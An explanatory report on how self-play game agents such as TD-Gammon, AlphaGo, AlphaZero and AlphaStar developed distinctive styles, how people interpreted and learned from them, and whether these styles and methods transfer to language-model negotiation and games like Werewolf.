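# How far the strategic style of self-trained game agents transfers to games of language and negotiation

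## Self-play, kinds of game, and three meanings of transfer

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against copies or earlier versions of itself. Arthur Samuel began a checkers program in 1949, and its later versions learned partly in this way. The method became famous in March 2016, when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that commentators found AlphaGo's style refreshing and some of its moves beautiful. AlphaGo was first trained on records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, learned from self-play alone and became stronger than AlphaGo.

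In Go and chess, a player wins by moves alone. In much of human strategy, people also bargain, look for allies, make promises and sometimes lie. Researchers now train programs for games of that kind too, and this report examines whether the strength and distinctive style of the board-game programs transfer to them. The answer depends on which of at least three things "transfer" means and, for each meaning, on the kind of game.

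### How self-play works

Self-play belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the rewards its actions bring. The agent's policy is the rule that gives, for each situation, an action or a probability for every possible action. Its value function gives the total reward to expect from a situation onward if the agent follows its policy. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds the subject from these concepts. In a board game, the reward usually arrives only at the end, so the value of a position is a forecast of the result. In search, the program simulates possible continuations before moving and uses the results to choose its move.

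DeepMind built AlphaZero in 2017 to play Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. It is built around a neural network, a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, called weights, change during training. The network started with random weights and no knowledge beyond the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). For any position, the network produces a probability for each move (the policy) and one number that forecasts the result (the value).

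Then the loop runs. The program plays a whole game against itself and searches before every move. The search favours moves that look probable and good to the network and that it has not yet tried often, and it ends with a revised set of move probabilities. The rules score the finished game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights to shrink this quantity:

(z − v)² − π · log p

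The first term grows as the forecast v differs more from the actual result z, and the second grows as the network's move probabilities p differ more from the search's probabilities π. A small extra term keeps the weights from becoming too large. The updated network then plays both sides of the next games, and the process repeats. Plaat reports that AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move and played 4.9 million games in three days.

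In this loop, the agent is rewarded only for the result, so any style of play it develops is a by-product. The agent also never meets a player that learned differently from itself, and this limitation matters more in games that require partners.

### Kinds of game

Three properties sort the games that matter here: how many players there are, whether their interests are wholly opposed, and whether anything is hidden.

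*OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), a software library of games for research, calls a game zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero at every ending, and general-sum if nothing constrains the total. Many general-sum games are mixed-motive, meaning the players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. For hidden information, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard examples of Go, where both players see every stone, and Texas Hold'em poker, where nobody sees the other players' private cards.

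| Game | Players | Interests | What is hidden | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 2 | Zero-sum | Nothing | None |
| Two-player poker | 2 | Zero-sum | Cards | Not needed |
| Diplomacy | 7 | Mixed-motive | Orders, private conversations | Central in the usual form |
| Haggle over a price | 2 | Mixed-motive | Each side's limit | Central |
| Werewolf | Two teams | Opposed between teams, shared within them | Who is on which team | Nearly the whole game |

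Sources classify poker differently. Plaat lists it as a multiplayer game that is not zero-sum, while Lanctot and colleagues list small poker games as zero-sum. Apart from the house's fee, the chips won in a poker game equal the chips lost, however many people play. But with a third player, two players can both gain at the third's expense. In a two-player zero-sum game, no arrangement can help both players, so they have nothing to negotiate. Of the five games in the table, only Go and two-player poker fit this description.

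Diplomacy is a board game of war and alliance in which all players move at once, without seeing each other's orders. Werewolf divides a group into villagers and a few secret werewolves, so villagers cannot be sure who their teammates are. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, describes it as a team game played entirely in natural language, in which villagers must find the werewolves by talking.

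Haggling over a price is the simplest mixed-motive case. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) illustrates it with a bag of rice that the buyer can get elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller can sell elsewhere for $1.00. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their combined gain is one dollar. They compete over how to split that dollar, but both want a deal because neither gains anything if the talks fail. Usually each knows only their own limit, much as poker players know only their own cards. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) makes the same comparison between poker players and rival bidders for a house.

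A game can involve negotiation and still be zero-sum rather than mixed-motive. *Stratagem* (2026), which trains language models by self-play, includes a "Simple Negotiation" in which two players trade wood and gold. It classes this game as zero-sum, along with noughts and crosses and a three-card poker. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) also counts a negotiation over five resources among its adversarial tasks. If the score records only who came out ahead, a trade that benefits both players equally improves neither player's score. Success at such a game is therefore closer to success at poker than to success at a sale from which both sides can gain.

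### Equilibrium and exploitability

Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round, and each picks every sign at random a third of the time. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes their pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. If one of them instead picks rock half the time and the other two signs a quarter of the time each, an opponent who notices can play paper every round, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter of them, for an average gain of 25 cents a round. That gain is the strategy's exploitability, the amount an opponent tailored to beat it can win on average. In a game as large as Go, nobody can compute the perfect tailored opponent, so researchers train an opponent against the frozen agent and measure how much it wins.

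In two-player zero-sum games, as Lanctot and colleagues explain, equilibrium strategies count as optimal because they guarantee the best possible worst-case result against any opponent. This gives self-play a definite target. The target is less clear in bargaining, where there can be several equilibria. Suppose a rice buyer and a rice seller each write down a price in secret, and trade only if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. If both write $1.20, or both write $1.80, neither gains by changing their price alone. But a seller who has learned to ask $1.80 and a buyer who has learned to bid $1.20 will never trade, even though each is playing their part in an equilibrium.

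### Language models and reinforcement fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeating this prediction. Unlike AlphaZero, it starts self-play with weights that already reflect how people argue, flatter and bargain. If self-play then improves it, its play draws on both the human text and the self-play, and it can be hard to tell how much comes from each.

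Reinforcement fine-tuning changes the weights further by rewarding outputs that score well. The policy is now a rule for choosing the next words, and a turn of conversation replaces a move. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four models of different sizes as sellers over contracts with seven to ten terms. The seller received its own gain, on a scale from 0 to 1, if a deal closed and −0.3 if none did. It lost a small amount for malformed turns and for dragging out the talks. Training compared the scores within a group of dialogues and made the words of the better ones more probable, while a penalty kept the model near its starting point. No part of the reward dealt with tactics or wording.

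Such training can visibly change how a model bargains. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows one model buying the same product before and after training, with a list price of $70 and a budget of $56. Before training, it opened at $50 and went to its $56 limit on the second turn. After training, it opened at $10, then raised its offer to $25 and then $30. This is a single pair of dialogues chosen as an illustration, but differences of this kind can be counted across many dialogues.

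Reinforcement fine-tuning does not require self-play. Tabacof and Joglekar trained their sellers against two OpenAI models that acted as buyers and did not learn during training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues combined reinforcement fine-tuning with self-play in one experiment, in which a small open model, Qwen3-8B, learned the buyer's and seller's parts jointly.

### Style as something to count

Style here means recurring traits of play that an observer can describe and measure, such as how often an agent sacrifices a piece, how large its bets are or how high its first offer is. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025), a dissertation on measuring style in games, distinguishes differences in how agents make decisions from differences in the resulting behavior. Differences in behavior are safer to rely on because identifying them requires no guess about what happens inside a network.

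Style is also distinct from strength. Tabacof and Joglekar trained two versions of their largest seller with different settings, and their scores were indistinguishable on the test, but one version began 30.3% of its turns with the same three words and the other 14.4%. Another trait, naming a contract term in the opening turn, bears more directly on strategy. Before training, the sellers did this in 0.4% to 26% of negotiations, depending on their size; after the more intensive training, the two largest did it in 76.6% and 99.7%. Tabacof and Joglekar chose these measures after seeing the results, so the measures are better suited to describing the trained sellers than to confirming a theory about them.

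### Three meanings of transfer

The first thing that might transfer is the trained agent itself, playing a new game with the same weights. The cleanest measure is its performance on the new game before any training on it, which *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) calls "zero-shot" or "jumpstart" transfer. A better score than the same network had before training on the first game is evidence of transfer, and no improvement in a test large enough to detect one is evidence against it. Board-game programs do not transfer in this way. Plaat notes that an AlphaZero network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

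A language model can at least take part in any game that runs on text, which makes the test of transfer more interesting. Kelly reports that in February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Game Arena's rankings for both chess and Werewolf. That does not show that skill at one game helped with the other, because a general model has presumably read plenty about both. A better test would be to measure the same model's skill at the second game before and after training on the first. Tabacof and Joglekar did something close to this on a smaller scale when they kept used-car sales out of training and tested the sellers on them afterwards. Only two of the eight measured gains were clearly above zero, though with just 128 negotiations per seller, the test could have missed modest gains. The car sale also had the same underlying structure as the training tasks.

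Second, the training method may transfer, meaning that researchers can discard the old weights, run the same procedure in the new game and again get a strong player. AlphaZero is the model case, because Silver and colleagues used almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi but trained a separate network for each. Evidence against this would be training that stalls, or an agent that does well against its own copies but badly against everyone else.

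In mixed-motive games, whether self-play counts as a success can also depend on whether "strong" means bargaining hard or achieving a high joint gain. In the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, joint self-play led to aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and produced less total gain than the untrained model had. The two sides' gains in their set-up always add up to the full surplus when a deal closes, so the total can fall only when deals fail.

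Finally, the traits of play may transfer. The evidence is a count showing that the same trait, defined in advance, appears in the new game more often among self-trained agents than among comparable players with other training. The comparison group is essential because hard opening offers from trained sellers alone prove little about self-play. People also open high, and the sellers in Tabacof and Joglekar learned to do so against fixed buyers. The definition of the trait can also be wrong. A sacrifice in chess and a concession in a negotiation both give something up, but a concession gives the other side a benefit that it may keep for good, so calling them one trait needs its own support.

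AlphaZero's trained chess agent could not sell a used car. Its input is a set of grids that encode the pieces on a board, and its output is a choice among chess moves, so it could not read an offer such as "Would you take $9,000?" or reply to it.

The training method transfers better. One can write the car sale as a game, give each side a private limit and a reward equal to its profit, and let a language model practise both parts. The experiment with Qwen3-8B did nearly this, but with groceries instead of cars. It is a partial case of AlphaZero's method because it kept the loop of playing, scoring and adjusting but started with a model trained on human text instead of random weights.

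One example of a trait is the habit of giving up material early for a lasting advantage. A car seller might do something similar by offering free winter tyres in the first minute and getting a higher price in the end. A language model could do this often without any self-play, having learned it from what salespeople write, and a seller trained by self-play could make excellent profits without ever doing it.

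## What is distinctive about the play of self-trained agents

Most claims about the style of self-trained agents are based on six programs. Four play board games. OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, in which each player builds an economy and an army in real time. The programs' different starting points, rewards and amounts of lookahead help explain how they play.

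| Program | Game | Learned first from | Reward | Lookahead during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | Backgammon | Random play | Win, with more for a double win | Very short |
| AlphaGo | Go | Human games | Win or loss | Deep search |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | Random play | Win or loss | Deep search |
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi, Go | Random play | Win, draw or loss | Deep search |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | Random play | Winning, plus kills, gold and other interim goals | None |
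| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | Human games | Mainly win or loss | None |

### A changed opening in backgammon

Self-play was changing how experts played backgammon more than twenty years before AlphaGo. For about three decades, nearly every expert who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 used the 1 to move a single checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, a move called "slotting". The opponent may hit the lone checker and send it back to the far end of the board, but if they miss, the player can quickly build a strong position. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured "splitting" the two rearmost checkers instead. Tesauro (1995) reports in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that after the former world champion Bill Robertie published the analysis in 1992, a few top players tried the split and won tournaments with it, and by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from tournament play.

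The published analysis was a rollout, in which a program plays out each candidate position thousands of times with different dice rolls and compares the average results. TD-Gammon played both sides in its own rollouts, so its errors could in principle have favoured the moves it already rated highly. The tournament results are better evidence because they come from games between people.

TD-Gammon was not yet stronger than the best humans when it produced this idea, so a program can be original without being superhuman. Version 1.0 lost a net 13 points over 51 games against three leading players, and version 2.1 later lost a 40-game session to Robertie by a single point. Tesauro's explanation is that TD-Gammon had no human games to imitate and therefore did not inherit human prejudices. That is only partly true of the strong versions. A network that saw just the positions of the checkers reached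 a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. Tesauro raised it to master level by adding features he had designed by hand for an earlier program. These features encoded expert concepts, which gave the program human guidance about what to look at but not about which move to prefer.

Kit Woolsey, one of backgammon's most respected analysts, found TD-Gammon's judgment better than his own in vague positions, especially when choosing between bold and safe plays. He found its technique worse in simple positions that a person can calculate. Tesauro expected that one more step of lookahead would remove many of its endgame errors.

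The dice in backgammon also helped by pushing both sides into varied positions. Tesauro warned that in a game without chance, self-play may explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that holds up against a copy of itself. AlphaZero's training addressed this by adding random noise to the move probabilities.

### AlphaGo's unlikely move and its narrow wins

AlphaGo first learned from human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the expert's next move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of it by self-play, and the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. But the original was better at suggesting moves to the search. They thought this was presumably because people consider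 a wider range of promising moves. Self-play mattered more for the value network, which learned to predict results by training on games the improved copy played against itself. The complete program beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015.

This division of labour helps explain AlphaGo's famous move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's, at a stage when players normally stay on the third or fourth line. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo's search gave each move a bonus, which was larger for moves that the human-trained network rated likely and shrank each time the search tried the move. A move with a tiny bonus is rarely tried at first, but once the search has tried it, good results can raise it above moves that looked more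 natural. Move 37 therefore cannot have come from a lack of human examples, since AlphaGo had millions of them and they made its search less likely to try the move.

AlphaGo won its first game against Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. VentureBeat's *Google’s AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) reports DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis's explanation that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not the size of the win. People often illustrate this by saying that it would choose a 90% chance of winning by one point over an 80% chance of winning by ten. Irpan (2016) objects that this illustration wrongly implies that the margin plays a part in AlphaGo's choice. Its reward was +1 for any win and −1 for any loss, so extra points matter only if they make a win more likely. The professional Michael Redmond noted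 in the American Go E-Journal (2017) that AlphaGo gave points away in the endgame and still won by the minimum.

The same reward should produce odd play when the agent is behind, because a loss by one point is no worse than a loss by thirty. AlphaGo played this way in game four against Lee, the only game of the match it lost. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf (2016) points to moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost AlphaGo points or future chances. A human in that position would usually try to keep the score close and wait for a mistake. The reward thus explains two seemingly opposite habits, excessive calm when ahead and wildness when behind, which makes this the best-supported causal explanation in this section.

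AlphaGo also played the corners in new ways. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes an early invasion at the 3-3 point, which takes territory in the corner but was traditionally thought to give the opponent too much strength facing the centre. AlphaGo left out several exchanges from the textbook sequence and so conceded less. Professionals began to copy the move, but *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (Nextgov, 2017) reports that by October 2017 it had not brought them clearly consistent wins. The Korean professional Kim Jiseok won a tournament game with another of AlphaGo's corner variations.

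Such examples are hard to reduce to a fixed preference, such as one for influence over territory, because AlphaGo made opposite trades in two games that Baker and Fan show side by side. In one, it let White have three corners in return for influence across the whole board. In the other, it played six stones along the second line, which every Go student learns to avoid, and gave White both strength and influence for four points of territory. Both games fit the description that AlphaGo judged the whole board each time, but that is much harder to count than a preference for influence.

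### Which human openings survived

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and, after three days, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Its developers also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse. The developers concluded, in a passage that Discover quotes, that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". Because the two networks had the same design, this comparison is better evidence than any single strange move for the view that self-play itself produces a different way of playing.

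Self-trained agents still rediscovered a lot of human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero found common corner sequences, used them for a time and eventually favoured variants that people had not known. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero discovered the twelve most common openings in a large online database of human chess games and played each of them frequently during training. In shogi, it often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other.

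When a program that has never seen a human game arrives at a human opening, the opening is probably strong and not merely a custom. An opening that the program abandons is harder to judge. Self-play favours whatever scores better, even by a fraction of a percent, so the abandoned opening may be bad or may be almost as good as what replaced it.

### AlphaZero's sacrifices

In the full evaluation of 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against the chess program Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won 91.2% of its shogi games against the program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero had won an earlier 100-game match against Stockfish without a loss, with a fixed minute per move. The 2018 match allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings.

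Players paid at least as much attention to how AlphaZero won as to the fact that it won. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, quoted in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), describes pieces that swarm around the enemy king and a constant effort to keep its own pieces mobile and the opponent's cramped. AlphaZero gave up material early for gains that came much later. In *Game Changer*, written with Natasha Regan, Sadler adds that it often advanced its rook's pawn early towards the opponent's castled king, where the pawn takes away squares and can trouble the opponent for the rest of the game. In shogi, the champion Yoshiharu Habu was struck by AlphaZero moving its king to the centre of the board, which shogi theory advises against.

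The way AlphaZero evaluates positions may explain its sacrifices. The Stockfish of that time scored a position by adding up weighted features that people had chosen, such as the value of each piece, pawn structure and king safety. If it gave up a knight, its score immediately fell by about three pawns, and the sacrifice looked good only if other features made up the difference or the search found a concrete gain. AlphaZero's network has no separate term for material. It predicts the result from the whole position, so it can immediately rate a knight sacrifice highly if it leads to thirty moves of pressure. Deeper calculation is an unlikely explanation, since AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million and still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

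The reward may contribute too. AlphaZero maximises its expected result, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose a quiet move leads to a certain draw, and a sacrifice wins 40% of the time, draws 35% and loses 25%. The sacrifice is worth 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, so AlphaZero should play it. Nearly the same objective made AlphaGo look cautious, but it can make a chess program look reckless because quiet chess so often ends in a draw.

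It is uncertain how much of this is due to self-play. AlphaZero differed from Stockfish in its evaluation, search and training, and the published matches do not separate the effects of these differences. A network trained to predict results from human games would also have had no fixed value for a knight, and it might have sacrificed pieces just as freely. Resolving this for chess would require a comparison like the Go experiment, which used two networks of the same design.

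### Video games and interim rewards

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 from random play, mostly against its current self and partly against past versions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public, all with a restricted choice of heroes. It moved heroes back and forth across the map more often than human teams do, attacked with badly wounded heroes where people would have retreated, and used up items and slow-recharging abilities that people tend to save.

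OpenAI Five's aggression may come from its rewards rather than from a lack of human timidity. A game of Dota 2 lasts most of an hour and involves thousands of decisions, so a reward at the end gives very little guidance, and OpenAI added smaller rewards along the way for such things as kills and gold. Berner and colleagues themselves think that these rewards probably influenced the style. An agent that is rewarded for every kill has a reason to fight early, whether or not it has discovered that early fights win games. AlphaGo's thin margins also follow from its reward, which, unlike OpenAI Five's, counted only whether it won.

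AlphaStar, like AlphaGo, started by imitating people. DeepMind (2019) reports that imitation alone produced an agent that beat StarCraft II's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games. A league of agents then trained against one another, some of which specialised in finding the others' weaknesses. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the final version ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. In Gizmodo, the professional Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer described its strategies and style as "entirely its own". This is striking because AlphaStar had learned the basics by copying people, and a penalty kept it close to human play during the later training.

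AlphaStar's style of play changed as the league of agents it trained against changed. Risky early rushes were common at first and faded as training went on. Later agents built more workers than human players thought sensible, or sacrificed two expensive flying units to disrupt the opponent's economy. A rush works only while opponents cannot stop it, so in this case the style depended on which other agents were in the league.

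### Whether style belongs to the agent

AlphaGo is the clearest case against treating an agent's style as fixed. Will Lockhart, a Go player and film-maker, told Nextgov that AlphaGo seemed to be "inevitably marching toward victory" against Ke Jie, while its games against itself were like "people sword-fighting on a tightrope". Nextgov describes the program that played itself as the same one that had beaten the champions.

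The win-probability reward explains at least part of the contrast. Against a human, AlphaGo soon had a lead that it could protect with simple moves, but it rarely had one against itself. In one self-play game that Fan reviews in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, two leading professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, thought White was winning easily after about 80 moves, while AlphaGo estimated White's chance of winning at only 51.5%. The advantage then passed to Black, at 56%, before White took it back and won. With the game that close, neither side had a safe lead to protect. Human opponents may also contribute to the contrast by steering towards quieter positions, since they play half the moves.

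An agent's play also depends on how long it has to think and how far its training has progressed. Two other games in Fan's series allowed five seconds a move, while this one allowed one to two minutes. Fan calls the difference "night and day" and thinks it helps explain one of White's boldest moves. Redmond found that AlphaGo had "changed dramatically" after five more months of self-play.

Some habits are more stable. Sadler was impressed that AlphaZero imposed its style across a very wide range of openings. 361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns* found one corner manoeuvre, with an immediate sacrifice of a stone, in about five of 20 published games against the AlphaGo version that beat Lee. However, the opponent was the same each time and had to invade the corner before AlphaGo Zero could respond this way.

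A trait that appears in a single training run may be an accident of that run, so a claim about self-trained agents in general needs evidence from several runs, with matched opponents and thinking time. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times and got similar strength each time, but equally strong agents can still differ in style, as Tabacof and Joglekar's two equally successful sellers did. The AlphaStar league deliberately included agents with different strategies.

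### Which causes remain when players talk

The reward would still shape play in a game with talk, though not always in the same direction. A rice seller rewarded with its profit is trained to maximise the margin, so unlike AlphaGo it should favour larger wins. If the reward is instead 1 for any sale above the $1.00 that the seller could get elsewhere, and 0 otherwise, then $1.01 is as good as $1.80, and narrow wins should return. Werewolf is closer to Go because a team simply wins or loses. Interim rewards would matter at least as much as in Dota 2. For example, a seller that loses reward for every extra turn may look decisive only because it is avoiding that penalty.

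Search is harder to carry over. In Go, the rules determine what the board looks like after a move, and a copy of the program can supply a strong reply. Because no rule determines what a buyer will accept after hearing "that's my final offer", a program needs a model of how the listener will react in order to look ahead. If the model's predictions are bad, the search can give a high rating to a poor sentence.

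Independence from human examples is the cause least likely to carry over fully to language games. A language model starts from human text, so AlphaGo and AlphaStar, which first learned from human games, are better precedents for it than AlphaZero. Their records suggest that unusual play is still possible from such a start. Starting from random play would also create a problem in conversation that it does not create in chess. The rules of chess guarantee that AlphaZero's moves have their full effect on any opponent, even when it abandons human openings. Words affect only someone who understands them, so an agent that learned to talk without human examples would be able to talk only to its copies.

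## How people interpret unusual moves, and how the interpretations are tested

Michael Redmond, commentating live on AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, thought move 37 was a mistake. Fan Hui, who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, said it was "not a human move". Both reactions appear in *Seoul · 2016-03-10 Game 2 · Move 37 AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*. Lee had regarded AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." In 2017 Demis Hassabis described AlphaZero's chess as "almost alien".

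These words describe how the play felt to experts. They don't explain why a program chose a strange move or establish whether the move was good. It may have been a creative idea, one step in a deep plan, a by-product of the reward, or an error that the opponent failed to exploit. AlphaGo won the game, but it could have done so in any of these cases.

### What each reading predicts

A commenter under *What was so great about Move 37* points out that "creativity" needs a definition before anyone can test whether a move shows it. If a creative idea is one that is both new and valuable, Move 37 should hold up under stronger analysis, and people who study it should be able to use the idea elsewhere. AlphaGo's heavy use of search does not count against calling the move creative in this sense, because search explains how the program found the move, not whether the move was new or good.

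If the move was part of a plan, the sequences AlphaGo calculated should include later moves that depend on it, and similar plans should appear in similar positions. If it was a by-product of the reward, a program with a different reward should choose a different move in the same position. Researchers can roughly check this with KataGo, a strong open-source Go program that also learned by self-play, because it estimates points as well as the chance of winning. A move that looks good on both measures has little to do with AlphaGo being rewarded for winning regardless of the margin.

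A stronger program that examines a game should find errors the opponent didn't punish. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo* reports that modern programs find inefficient moves in AlphaGo's earlier match against Fan Hui, but its examples are solid, conservative moves that looked normal to experts at the time. How strange a move looks to people is therefore a poor guide to whether it is a mistake.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

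If AlphaZero's play were truly alien, human chess concepts should be of little use in describing what happens inside its network. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* using probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a known quantity from a network's internal activity. Conventional chess engines already contain formulas for many human concepts, such as passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop), mobility and king safety, so the researchers could calculate the correct values for any position. They fitted probes for each concept at every stage of the network's processing and at many points during training.

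Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's internal activity than from the raw board. This suggests that the network had computed something closely related to them, although it had never seen a human game. Many of the concepts appeared at about the same time, early in training, while the program's choice of moves was changing rapidly. A second training run produced a very similar pattern.

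McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's forecasts of a game's result from the human concepts alone. Material was the main predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later. That order fits AlphaZero's famous sacrifices, since a player who gives up a knight for an attack is trading material for an advantage in king safety and mobility.

The probes show only correlation, because a network can contain information about king safety without using it to choose a move. The reconstructions were also incomplete, so the network may have knowledge that human concepts do not cover.

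### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for that remaining knowledge in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025). They cite move 37 as an example of "machine-unique knowledge" and asked whether people could learn such knowledge.

The researchers started from AlphaZero's search, which produces a top-rated line of play and lower-rated alternatives. For each candidate concept, they looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the top-rated line from the others. The method favoured directions that used few of the network's features, so that each would capture one idea. Because it compared whole sequences of moves, it could find plans as well as properties of a single position.

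Schut and colleagues then discarded most of the candidate concepts, keeping those with information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. They also checked that each concept was teachable, by testing whether another program that did not know it could learn it from examples and then do better on a related task.

Schut and colleagues turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles for four top grandmasters. The grandmasters solved some puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's moves in others, and then solved a new set. All four improved. In one example, most players would continue a kingside attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the edge of the board to regroup its pieces on the queenside, which the researchers describe as the only plan that keeps the advantage.

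This is good evidence that some strange moves are part of a plan, because an isolated trick would not help anyone solve a different position. The grandmasters' feedback also suggested that they understood the plans. Schut and colleagues conjecture that people learn early which concepts matter in which kind of position, while AlphaZero combines them more freely. If they are right, much of what looks alien in AlphaZero's play comes from combining concepts people already know in ways they don't expect.

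The study scored grandmasters on whether they found the move AlphaZero would play, so they could score well even if AlphaZero's move was wrong. The sample was only four people, and practice with this kind of puzzle may explain some of their improvement. The study shows that people can learn AlphaZero's ideas, but the evidence that those ideas are correct comes from AlphaZero's strength and from separate analysis of the positions.

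### What happened to human Go

A much larger test examined whether professionals played better after they had seen programs like AlphaGo. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the best move KataGo could find. They needed an outside measure because every game one professional wins is lost by another, so the group's overall win rate can't show improvement.

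Quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Novelty rose too. Shin and colleagues measured it by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not already in their records. That move should come later every year because the records keep growing, but after AlphaGo it came earlier.

After AlphaGo, professional Go players' novel moves improved more than their other moves. Before AlphaGo, a novel move scored on average 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves by the same players at the same stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.09, because novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

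Players might have improved simply by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this by removing the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement. It also appeared in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's line, and in moves 21 to 50, by which time 99% of games have left every known sequence.

*How Go players disempower themselves to AI* (Vazquez Nuñez, 2026) argues that all the improvement comes before move 60, where players can mimic programs, and that play in the decisive later part of the game is no better than before. Shin and colleagues examined only the first 60 moves, so their study cannot test whether later play improved. The gains after move 20 suggest that players learned more than fixed sequences, but good habits in the opening may not carry over to a fight at move 150. One reader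 of the essay proposes that the opening is where programs have produced the most knowledge that people can use.

The study also used KataGo to grade play, which is a problem because KataGo learned in much the same way as the programs that professionals were studying. A player who picked up a bias the programs share would get credit for it. This is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because professionals have strong reasons to drop an idea that loses games. The study is still evidence about the general value of what people learned from programs, but not much about any one move.

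### Training an opponent to find the errors

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked directly for errors. They kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, in games against it. The adversary started from random play and learned only from its own side of the games, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched for moves, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played old, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it started to win.

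The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that ran 4,096 simulations a move and was far stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it ran ten million simulations a move.

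The adversary that beats KataGo is a terrible Go player, and human amateurs beat it. Its strange moves work only because of one defect in KataGo, so anyone who judged them by that result alone would wrongly consider them brilliant.

In Go, the empty points next to a group of stones are its liberties, and a player captures the group by filling the last of them. To exploit KataGo, the adversary builds a small living group and gets KataGo to surround it, so that KataGo's stones join up in a large ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the stones, but its network rates them as safe, so it plays elsewhere. For most of the game, KataGo forecasts a more than 99% chance of winning, and this forecast often drops sharply just one move before the capture.

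Search does not reliably correct KataGo's error because the same network evaluates the position at the end of each simulated line. Unless a line continues to the capture, its evaluation can contain the same error.

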